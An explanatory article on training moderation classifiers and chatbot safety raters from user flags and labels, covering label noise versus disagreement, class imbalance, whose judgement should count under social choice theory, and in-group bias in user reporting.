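# Learning social norms from user-provided labels: noise, majority opinion and whose norms count

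## What it means to learn a norm from users' labels

Large online communities receive far more posts than anyone can read, so many use software that picks out likely rule violations and either blocks them or passes them to a human moderator. The software has to learn from examples of what the community accepts and what it doesn't. Users are an obvious source of these examples, because they report posts they find abusive and complain when the software blocks something harmless. Developers can then train the software on these reports and complaints. Developers of AI chatbots do something similar when they collect people's ratings of which replies are safe. In both cases, the examples are judgements by particular people, who sometimes make mistakes or disagree about what is acceptable.

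### Norms, behaviour and written rules

A social norm is an expectation about how to behave that members of a group share and uphold through approval and sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes sanctions that range from a disapproving look through gossip and ostracism to physical violence. It adds that norms can be more or less fair and that people can criticise and change them. Sanctions on a forum are milder, such as a rebuke, a report to the moderators or a ban.

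The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out two more exact definitions, both of which tie a norm to a group. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that enough of the relevant group follows it and enough of the group expects them to follow it too, perhaps with a penalty if they do not. For Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, a principle is a norm within a group when a significant proportion of the members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that this is so. Neither account requires everyone to comply or agree. A norm violation is therefore an act that breaks a norm as some stated group understands it, so the same remark can be a violation on one forum and a greeting on another.

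What people do is a poor guide to what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the descriptive norm (what most people do) from the injunctive norm (what most people approve or disapprove of) and showed that the two can differ. They tucked handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched 139 returning visitors. When the researchers had covered the floor with litter, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. General disapproval of littering presumably did not change between one two-hour block and the next; only the visible evidence of other people's conduct did. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a later replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering, though even a single piece of litter could lead people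 to break the norm. Software that learned only from what is common on a forum would mistake the descriptive norm for the injunctive one, and would class insults as normal in a thread full of them.

Private opinion can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Two people may therefore label the same post differently without disagreeing, if one answers "do I find this post abusive?" and the other answers "does this forum treat this post as abuse?"

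A written rule is also different from a norm. Moderators can rewrite "no abuse" in a minute, but they can't change what members expect of one another so directly. The wording doesn't specify which posts are abusive, so members judge that by the norm, and they may disagree.

### Who gives the labels

A label is a recorded judgement on whether an act violates a norm, and a labeller is anyone who gives one. Five kinds of label recur in this field.

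| Kind of label | Who gives it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A user | Volunteers a report that a post is a violation |
| Confirmation | A user | Accepts a verdict that the system has shown |
| Correction | A user | Refuses a verdict that the system has shown |
| Moderator removal | A moderator, often a volunteer | Takes a post down |
| Paid annotation | A hired worker, often from outside the community | Answers a set question about a post |

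In *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2021) proposed a system that collects users' judgements on both the edits it blocks and the edits it accepts. When a member of Wikipedia tries to edit an article, the system estimates whether the edit is vandalism. If so, it blocks the edit, shows the editor which features most influenced its decision, and logs the attempt so that other members can object that the edit was harmless, which is called a correction. If the system accepts the edit, members can still report it as vandalism, which is called a flag. Corrections and flags can then be used in the next round of training, though the 2021 paper left that step for future work. The section on collecting labels covers who flags edits and why.

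A moderator's removal of a comment carries more authority than a user's flag, but it often shows little more about which rule the comment broke. Chandrasekharan (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, collected over 2 million comments that moderators of 100 Reddit communities had removed. The data did not record what kind of rule each comment had broken, so Chandrasekharan combined classifiers, a statistical grouping of topics and reading by hand to identify eight norms that most parts of Reddit enforce, including norms against personal attacks and bigotry.

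AI agents also find unexplained sanctions hard to interpret. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent built on a language model joined a group of agents that shared their reasoning on exam questions only if the newcomer's message obeyed a hidden rule. Otherwise the group replied "No response." In one test the rule required a particular symbol, but the group's members also habitually used a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", none of which was enforced. One description of the norm from the experiment listed all four as compulsory, and newcomers kept copying the habits even when the researchers penalised the copying. This confused what members usually did (the descriptive norm) with what the group required (the injunctive norm). Software that saw only which posts were removed and which stayed up would confuse the two in much the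 same way.

The absence of a removal is even weaker evidence. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that moderators of 97 popular Reddit communities removed about one in twenty of the comments that broke the eight norms in 2016, and about one in ten in 2020. A developer who treated every remaining comment as acceptable would train a model on many unlabelled violations.

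### What a classifier does with the labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to a category, here "violation" or "no violation". Its output for a post is the system's verdict. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a week, and 700 of them (7%) break its rule against abuse. That proportion is realistic, since Park and colleagues found that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020–2021 broke the eight norms.

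One common kind of classifier first turns a post into numbers, called features, such as the count of swear words or the share of characters that are letters. It then weighs and adds them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability that the post is a violation, each x is a feature, and each β is a weight. Training adjusts the weights to bring the estimated probabilities as close as possible to the labels on past posts. The classifier then computes p for each new post and blocks the post if p exceeds a threshold, such as one half. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues used a variant in which a small decision tree first sorts the edits into five groups, each with its own equation of this form.

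This procedure fits the labels without any reference to the norm, so any feature that correlates with the labels can get a high weight. When someone added "i like man!!" to the Wikipedia article on asteroids, the features that contributed most to classifying the edit as vandalism were an automatically computed trust score, the past behaviour of editors from the same country, and the share of letters in the text. The classification was reasonable, but an experienced Wikipedia editor would be unlikely to give those reasons for it.

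Recall is the share of real violations that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are real violations. On the vandalism data, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues obtained a recall of 63.8% and a precision of 78.1%. A classifier with the same figures would catch about 447 of the forum's 700 abusive posts and miss 253. It would block about 572 posts a week, of which around 125 would be harmless.

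The same Wikipedia classifier had an overall accuracy of 96%, but this figure overstates how well it detected vandalism. Only 2,394 of the 32,439 edits were vandalism, so a program that accepted every edit would have been right 92.6% of the time. On the forum, a program that never blocked anything would be 93% accurate but have a recall of zero. This problem is called class imbalance. When one category is rare, the common category dominates both the accuracy figure and the training, so a classifier can have high accuracy while missing the cases it is meant to find.

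Developers can counter the imbalance by training on equal numbers of violations and acceptable posts, as Park and colleagues did. They can also lower the threshold, which catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Park and colleagues similarly pushed recall to 0.99, then paid people to check the comments that the classifiers had picked out. On the forum, that recall would mean catching 693 of the 700 abusive posts, along with many harmless ones that somebody must read. Which mistake is worse depends on what happens to flagged posts. A false alarm takes only a minute of a moderator's time if the post is sent for review, but it denies the author a say in the discussion if the post is deleted.

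### When a label and a verdict differ

Suppose the classifier accepts a post and a member flags it. The classifier may be wrong, in which case the flag is the kind of correction its developers wanted. But the member may have pressed the wrong button or misunderstood what the button was for. The member may have seen an insult without knowing that the two people involved are old friends who talk like that. Or the member may have understood the post and hold a stricter norm than others on the forum. All these cases produce the same record, a single flag on the post.

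Raters misread the task fairly often, and not only through carelessness. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some systematically marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had properly refused. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of objecting, and the instructions did not make clear whether they were right to do so. Clearer instructions would help with raters who judged the wrong thing, but not with those who understand the question and answer it differently.

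Label noise consists of labels that differ from what the labeller would say on careful reflection. Disagreement is a stable difference in judgement between labellers, which remains when the noise is gone. In older practice, builders of machine learning datasets assumed that each item had one correct label and treated every departure from it as noise, including disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how researchers came to doubt that assumption, partly because disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings.

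Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction in a formula. They write the judgement that labeller i would stand by on item j as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the reading that the population shares and δᵢⱼ is the stable way in which this labeller departs from it. Fatigue, distraction and the like then come between the judgement and the label that the person actually gives. If the aim is to recover the shared reading, δᵢⱼ is an error to remove. If the aim is to recover this labeller's own judgement, δᵢⱼ is part of the right answer.

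The choice of what counts as an error makes a difference on real data. Chew and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had each judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same people reviewed the answers without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors clustered on particular items and varied much less between labellers. When they counted an answer as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, errors depended heavily on the labeller and hardly clustered on items. The study had only four labellers, and its task concerned logic more than manners, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forums. But the same labels would surely yield two different accounts of error there too.

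The forum's figure of 700 abusive posts depends on whose judgement defines abuse. Suppose it reflects the judgement of long-standing members, and that newcomers would also count as abuse 200 posts of rough teasing that the regulars accept. Suppose too that the classifier blocked 100 of these and let the other 100 through. By the regulars' norm, the 100 blocked posts make up most of the 125 false alarms, and precision is 78%. By the newcomers' norm, they are correct catches and the week contains 900 violations, so the same classifier decisions give a precision of about 96% and a recall of 61% instead of 64%. Whether a newcomer's flag on one of the teasing posts is a mistake likewise depends on which group's judgement the system is meant to reproduce.

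A system's target population is the people whose judgement it is meant to reproduce. Until somebody names that population, "error" has no definite meaning for the labels or for the system's verdicts. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues argue that a community must define its own violations, giving the example of African American members who greet one another with a word that outsiders would class as hate speech. Yet the vandalism labels in their experiment came from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, with at least three workers labelling each edit. The 63.8% recall therefore measures agreement with those workers. The experiment did not test how closely Wikipedia's editors would have agreed with them.

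This dependence determines the order of the work. Developers have to choose the target population first, because every later measurement refers to it. Then they can decide whom to collect labels from and in what form. Once they have the labels, they can try to separate mistakes from disagreement. They need to do this before combining several people's labels into one, because voting counts both in the same way. Next they fit the classifier to a community, and then they update it as the community's norms change. The last step is to limit how far users' feedback may change the system, because a group can agree on a norm and label consistently by it while still treating some of its members badly.

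## Choosing whose judgement the system should learn

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three questions: standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is the choice of a target population. Measurement is how to find out what each person with standing thinks, such as by a survey, a vote or a record of their behaviour. Aggregation is how to combine their views into the one the system follows. Building any system that learns norms from people involves a choice on all three, even if its developers never discussed them. For example, the Wikipedia vandalism detector of Freitas dos Santos and colleagues learned from paid workers (standing), who answered questions about individual edits (measurement). Their answers were combined into one label per edit (aggregation).

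Developers can't hand these decisions to the system or its users, because choosing a procedure for making them already requires an answer. Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a forum that lets its members vote on who may label posts must first decide which members can vote.

Whom a developer should consult also depends on the reason for consulting people. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, then everyone affected has a claim to be consulted. If crowds simply judge better than a lone designer, then the developer should consult whichever crowd judges best. But Baum notes that "better" needs a standard that doesn't come from the crowd itself, so a developer who gives this reason has already taken an ethical position. Some designers may consult the public to avoid making ethical choices, but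 they still make one when they decide whom to ask.

### One joke and three electorates

Suppose that 5% of a forum's readers are disabled and that a member posts a joke about a wheelchair user. Of the disabled readers, 80% judge it a violation of the forum's norm against abuse, and so do 20% of the others. If disabled readers make up a share s of the people asked, the share who call the joke a violation is

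0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

| People asked | Disabled share | Share who see a violation | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers | 5% | 23% | Acceptable |
| Disabled readers only | 100% | 80% | Violation |
| Panel with half its seats for each group | 50% | 50% | Tie |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on who votes. Disabled readers need half the seats, ten times their share of the readership, to reach a tie.

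Small panels make things worse for disabled readers. If 5% of readers are disabled and three labellers drawn at random from all readers judge each post, about 86% of posts (0.95³) will have no disabled labeller. Disabled readers would then have no say in most verdicts, even though their judgement counts in principle.

The wording of the question matters too, since a reader who isn't offended by the joke may still expect it to offend a disabled member. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her opinion of how people should drive would save fuel. The car's designers could defend either as a measure of her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, in which the estimated rates ran from −6% to infinity, and attributes much of that range to differences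 in method.

A majority vote also ignores how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose that leaving the joke up harms each reader who objects h times as much as removing it harms each reader who doesn't. Of every 100 readers, 23 object and 77 don't, so removal does less harm overall if 23h > 77, or h is above about 3.3. Weighing harms this way could protect a small group without reserving seats for it. But somebody has to estimate h, and Baum warns that it is hard to compare the strength of different people's views, especially when they hold values they refuse to trade off. For example, one reader may believe that a forum must never mock disabled people, while another believes that it must never censor a joke.

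### Who could have standing

The case for asking all members is that a norm depends on their support, so their views are the most direct evidence of it. However, the current membership depends partly on how the forum has treated people. If some members left because of jokes about wheelchair users, a survey of current members would miss them but include those who enjoyed the jokes. Developers could survey people who left recently and whose addresses they still have. Open membership is also easy to exploit. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people who want to shift a society's aggregate values could even try to alter the society itself. On a forum, they could do this easily by getting friends to join.

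Systems that learn from flags and corrections mostly learn the judgement of active members, who submit most of them. These members probably know the forum's habits best, but a few of them can dominate. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and according to Baum, a vocal minority repeatedly taught it obscenities that many other people didn't want. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have produced better results. This would stop one user from outvoting fifty, but members who never flag or correct anything would still have no influence.

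Moderators know the written rules, see many posts and have to answer for the results. But Park and colleagues found that moderators leave most violations up, so their past removals are a poor record of their judgement. Developers can avoid this problem by asking moderators to label a random sample of posts. That doesn't help if the moderators' norms differ from the members', and members who never chose their moderators then have some reason to complain.

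The people an act targets know best what it does to them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports evidence that labellers are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that models underestimate subtle slights against disabled people. Targets have a stake in the verdict, but so do members who like making such jokes, so excluding the targets wouldn't make it impartial. I am more worried about disagreement among the targets. In the example, a fifth of disabled readers see no violation, so whoever picks three or four disabled labellers may unknowingly pick which view the system learns.

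A forum's members can harm people who have never visited it, for instance by organising the harassment of a journalist. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates the users, designers and companies for whom a system acts from the people it affects, and argues that a system can serve some of these groups at the expense of others. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which will often include the public. They add that stakeholders typically aren't the people who do the labelling. But outsiders can misread a community's language and take a friendly greeting for hate speech. A forum could avoid some of these mistakes by giving outsiders a say only on posts about people outside it.

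The wider public has its strongest claim over chatbots that anyone may use, since almost anyone may be affected, but the public is difficult to reach. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people online in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balanced sample. Even so, 54% of participants were liberal or rather liberal, 19% were conservative or rather conservative, and only 4% were over 60. One country's public also can't speak for another's. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that tests the safety of AI models across cultures, three bilingual people with lived experience of the relevant place rated each reply. This brings in local knowledge, but the Tamil group for India had only four raters, so one unusual rater could affect many results.

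Experts can recognise harms that other people miss, such as coded threats, and can take more care over hard cases. Five people with academic backgrounds in fields such as philosophy and language technology labelled *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset for studying cultural values in language models. They labelled texts alone, met to discuss the difficult ones and then revised their labels. For every text, at least two of the three people assigned to it chose exactly the same set of labels. But all five were White and worked in the US, the UK or the EU, so their agreement is weak evidence of how people elsewhere would label the same texts. Experts could instead advise the labellers, for example by explaining a coded phrase, and let the labellers make the judgement.

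Which group has the best claim to judge depends on the norm. A rule about spoilers concerns almost only members, a rule about mocking disabled people concerns disabled readers in particular, and a rule against organised harassment concerns outsiders. Developers can therefore choose whose judgements count for each norm, or reserve places for particular groups, as on a jury.

### How much the choice changes a trained system

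Ali and colleagues tested whether models trained on different people's labels behave differently, since the choice of whose labels to use would matter little if they didn't. Participants each read five replies that a language model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender. They rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity (rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups) and emotional awareness (how well the reply took account of the user's feelings). The researchers collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-reply pairs.

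Ratings of the replies differed by gender, ethnicity and politics. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than those of comparable women, so if half of the women called a reply toxic, about 45% of the men would. The paper's summary describes this difference in odds as men rating replies "18% less toxic" than women. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher among Black participants than White ones, and 27% higher among conservatives than liberals. Neither ethnicity nor politics had a detectable effect on toxicity ratings.

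People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A developer who recruits women or conservatives will therefore get a range of opinions that leans one way.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Averaged across the seven, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Ali and colleagues treat these as differences of roughly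 three to five percentage points, so the choice of raters had a real but modest effect.

The rating scale and the method of combining ratings had effects at least as large. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when the researchers first replaced each reply's ratings with the majority's choice. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating gives the model more training examples, which may explain part of the difference. But averaging also leaves only one rating per reply, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229, so the number of examples probably isn't the whole reason. Reducing the five-point scale to two points weakened the effect from 0.242 to 0.198, although the two-point version also left out all the neutral answers.

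All these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. Ali and colleagues compared it with the judgement of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and they might have scored the trained models differently too.

### What social choice theory can settle

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual views into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) recommends it to developers who face conflicting feedback, and notes that the theory covers approvals, grades and judgements about propositions as well as rankings.

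The best-known difficulty with majority rule arises when there are three or more options. Suppose three moderators rank the possible penalties for a post. The first prefers a warning, then removal, then a ban. The second prefers removal, then a ban, then a warning. The third prefers a ban, then a warning, then removal. Two of the three prefer a warning to removal, two prefer removal to a ban, and two prefer a ban to a warning, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

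Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. Suppose a rule combines individuals' rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever those individual rankings are. If the rule also respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two, then there must be one person, a "dictator", such that the group ranks one option above another whenever that person strictly prefers it.

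Neither problem affects a plain verdict, which has only two options, violation or no violation. But a related problem appears when a rule has several parts. Suppose a forum defines abuse as a post that targets a member and demeans them. One moderator thinks a post does both, another thinks it targets a member without demeaning them, and a third thinks it is demeaning but doesn't target a member. A majority agrees with each part, but only one of the three moderators considers the post abuse. Developers who ask labellers about each part of a rule need to decide in advance whether to count votes on the parts or on the whole.

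Chatbot developers often ask people which of two replies they prefer and then fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score r, to the answers. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring reply y to reply y′ is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

When people disagree about what is desirable, fitting scores to their comparisons of replies works as a voting rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for each reply. In that case, the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer a reply to a randomly drawn alternative. This is because the best fit makes each reply's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the reply's score.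 If developers first replace every comparison with the majority's choice, the scores instead rank replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule.

The two rules can choose different winners from the same answers. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so it wins under Copeland's rule. Reply B wins under Borda's rule with an average share of 72.5%, because 45% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C, while A's average share is 55%. Borda's rule favours compromises that nobody ranks last, and Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers. Real reward models can also depart from either rule, since one set of parameters has to score every reply. The survey includes a proof that reward models fitted in some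 common ways can rank a reply below one that everybody likes less.

Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. If people split evenly between two replies, they may all be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild assumptions. For a small group that cares a great deal, such as the disabled readers in the example, the number of questions each person answers may matter as much as the voting rule.

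### People who would lose every vote

If disabled readers' views on a hundred similar jokes followed the same pattern, a vote of all readers would overrule most disabled readers every time. Baum warns that one person, one vote can lead to this kind of tyranny of the majority, and cites the US Senate, which gives every state two seats, as an attempt to prevent it. A defender of majority rule can reply that any such protection gives some people extra votes. On the panel with half its seats for each group, a disabled reader has 19 times the influence of a reader who isn't disabled. That weighting is defensible for jokes about disability, where disabled readers know more and have more at stake, but it would be hard to justify for posts about parking.

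A voting rule can't determine when such weights are fair, because it needs an electorate before it can produce a result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly observes that social choice seems unable to settle whose views should count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He instead proposes looking for fair principles that people with different values could accept. This is close to contractualism, the view that a principle is justified if the people who must live under it could reasonably agree to it.

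The philosopher John Rawls proposed a test of this kind, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Applied to the joke, each person would have a 23% chance of being a reader who objects. Someone who wanted the best average outcome would remove the joke if h, the relative harm of leaving it up, exceeded 3.3, as before. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would compare only the two individual losses and remove it if h exceeded 1. Fair-minded people could therefore still disagree if h were between 1 and 3.3. Developers also have to guess what people would accept behind the veil, unless they ask them. They could ask members to vote on a general principle, since some who tolerate a particular joke might still support a rule that protects the people it mocks.

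The people concerned could instead negotiate a standard for labellers to apply. LaCroix regards alignment as a continuing matter of governance and wants affected communities to be able to contest and reshape the decisions. On the forum, representatives of members, moderators and disabled readers might agree to ban jokes at disabled people's expense while allowing disabled members to joke about their own lives. Votes on individual posts would be unlikely to produce that distinction, because voters don't have to give reasons. Labellers would also be applying a standard rather than expressing a preference, much as the raters for *Pluralis v0.1* consulted written standards in borderline cases.

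Negotiation favours people with time and confidence, and labellers must still interpret the agreed wording. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups and other organisations could represent people who lack the technical knowledge to take part. Where that fails, a minority may need rules that no community can override.

Somebody must still choose the representatives and decide how much weight each group gets. Bachmann and colleagues want this decided democratically as well, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Baum's point about the first vote also applies to the council, because somebody has to appoint it. Developers can't avoid making that initial choice, but they can publish it in enough detail for others to challenge it. A forum might state that twelve readers, six of them disabled, judge whether each disputed post about disability breaks its rule against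 abuse, and that the post stays up if they tie.

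## Collecting flags, confirmations and corrections

After choosing a target population, developers need labels from it. They can wait for users to flag posts or ask some users to judge a sample. They can also show or hide the system's verdict, word the question in different ways, and ask for reasons or just a click. These choices affect which posts get labels and what the labels mean.

### Waiting for flags

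Flagging a post takes little effort, and flags direct moderators to the posts most likely to be violations. Suppose readers of the forum flag half of its 700 weekly violations and 3% of the other 9,300 posts (an assumed rate). They flag 629 posts, of which 350 are violations. A moderator who reads only flagged posts therefore finds a violation 56% of the time, compared with 7% for posts picked at random.

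The other 350 violations go unflagged and make up 3.7% of the 9,371 posts without a flag. As with comments that moderators leave up, a missing flag doesn't mean that anyone judged the post acceptable. A developer who treated every unflagged post as acceptable would mislabel half of the violations. Testing a classifier against flags would also give misleading results. A perfect classifier would block all 700 violations and nothing else, but its precision would appear to be 50% because readers flagged only half of those posts. Its recall would appear to be 56% because it would correctly leave up the 279 acceptable posts that readers flagged.

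The chance that a post gets flagged also depends on how many people see it. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of flagging an abusive post and a 0.1% chance of flagging an acceptable one. An abusive post with ten readers has an 18% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while an acceptable post with 500 readers has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Developers therefore need to record how many people saw each post. Readers also can't flag a post that the system has already blocked.

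Most people who see something harmful don't report it. *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) describes a trial by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which adults browsed six videos on a mock platform, three of them potentially harmful. The trial had 2,400 participants, according to Ofcom's *Behavioural insights for online safety*. When the report option was behind a "…" menu, 2% of participants reported something. A visible flag raised this to 6%, and adding a prompt for people who disliked or commented on a video raised it to 22%, with no loss of accuracy. Up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on the harmful videos, so many people who disapproved still didn't report. Ofcom warns that participants may have wanted to look responsible, and that prompts may work less well when people see them every day.

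The reasons people give for not reporting content also have little to do with whether they found it acceptable. In Ofcom's *Boosting safety online microtutorials*, 35% of those who hadn't reported harmful content said not knowing how was a barrier. Others doubt that a report would make any difference. Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Online Services* found that on some platforms users might have to click through several screens to report something, or it was unclear what would happen afterwards.

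Developers can instead treat a flag as evidence about the label. *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020) proposes a classifier that learns from an editorial team's labels and uses the identities of the users who flagged a message as features. The classifier could then learn whose flags usually match the editors' judgement. Its designers had built a simpler version, which used the number of flags to pick messages for manual review. Both versions work only on flagged messages, so neither can find violations that nobody reports.

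### Asking a sample of users

Somebody has to read unflagged posts to find those violations. Suppose the forum's labellers check all 629 flagged posts and a random tenth of the rest, which is 937 posts. They would find about 35 violations in that unflagged sample. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 350 missed violations, although chance alone could easily put the estimate anywhere between 240 and 460. The developer also gets reliable examples of acceptable posts, which flags can't provide. However, labellers have to read about 27 unflagged posts for each violation they find.

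A more targeted search should turn up more violations per post read. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, labelled posts that the platform had not flagged but that resembled ones it had moderated. This method can't show how many violations the platform missed in total, and it will tend to miss abuse that doesn't resemble earlier kinds. A forum could use most of its labelling effort on such a search and keep a small random sample as a check.

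Asking people directly also reduces the influence of the few users who flag often. However, people who agree to judge a sample may differ from other members too, and they judge posts outside the conversations where they would normally read them.

### How evenly people flag

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, tested whether people flag abuse of their own side more than abuse of the other side. They ran five preregistered experiments, each with 310 to 320 American participants after exclusions, about half from each side of a political issue. Participants read a short news story and then 48 comments, half of them abusive and half mildly critical. An abusive comment might call a party's supporters vermin, while a critical one might say that the party focused on the wrong issues. The researchers asked participants to flag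 comments they found offensive and would normally want to report.

| Issue | All abuse flagged | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 47.1% | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 52.4% | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 52.5% | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, comments about one side | 59.6% | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
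| Abortion, comments about both sides | 58.5% | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Participants flagged about half of the abuse and very little of the criticism, so they mostly distinguished the two. The paper's summary describes them as "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their own side. Those figures compare odds, which exaggerate the difference in rates when those are near one half. The flagging rates were 7% to 22% higher for abuse of their own side, or about 4 to 12 percentage points.

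The bias was proportionally much larger for criticism, which matters because most forums probably contain more criticism than abuse. Suppose a forum has 100 abusive and 1,000 critical comments about climate activists. At the rates in the climate experiment, a reader on the activists' side would flag about 57 abusive comments and 46 critical ones, a precision of 55%. A reader on the other side would flag about 49 abusive comments and 5 critical ones, a precision of 91%. This complicates the case for giving the targets of abuse a larger say, since they may catch more abuse but also report more fair criticism. However, political opponents aren't closely comparable to a group such as disabled readers.

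The bias didn't follow a consistent left-right pattern. On political parties, Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse of their own side and 41.8% of the abuse of Democrats, while Democrats flagged both at about 46%. When participants saw comments about both sides of the abortion debate, supporters of abortion rights flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side, and opponents flagged more of the criticism aimed at theirs. The overall gap on abuse was 3.8 points when participants saw comments about both sides, compared with 11.7 when they saw comments about only one. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both sides attacked may make people more even-handed. A developer who asks a sample of users to label posts could therefore show each user posts about both sides, though the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments.

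These rates are not reliable forecasts for a real forum. Participants were paid, had clear instructions to flag, and saw a feed in which nearly half the comments were abusive. The comments had no usernames, profile pictures or likes. Rates were far lower in Ofcom's trial, where participants had no instruction to report. The experiments also left out organised reporting and trusted flaggers, whose reports platforms prioritise.

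### What to ask

The question "Does this post break the forum's rule against abuse?" is about the norm itself, but labellers have to know the rule to answer it. Labellers in the Bluesky study followed the platform's official definitions instead of their own intuition, so they marked posts as safe if they were clearly labelled parody or used strong language aimed at nobody. Such definitions make labels more consistent. But if members no longer agree with the definitions, the system will learn the written rule instead of the norm.

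People can answer "Does it offend you?" without knowing the rules, and their answers show whom a post hurts. But they may be offended by fair criticism, or not be offended by abuse of someone they dislike. Enock and colleagues combined offence and willingness to report in one instruction, so a participant who left a comment unflagged may have found it inoffensive or may never report anything. Asking the two questions separately would distinguish these cases. A forum that wants to learn its norm should ask about the rule and could also ask about offence.

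Labellers' answers also depend on how much of the conversation they see. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments that crowd workers had judged toxic or not. The original workers saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. A later group, who also saw the comment being answered, called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a forum would be unwise to show labellers a reply without the comment it answers.

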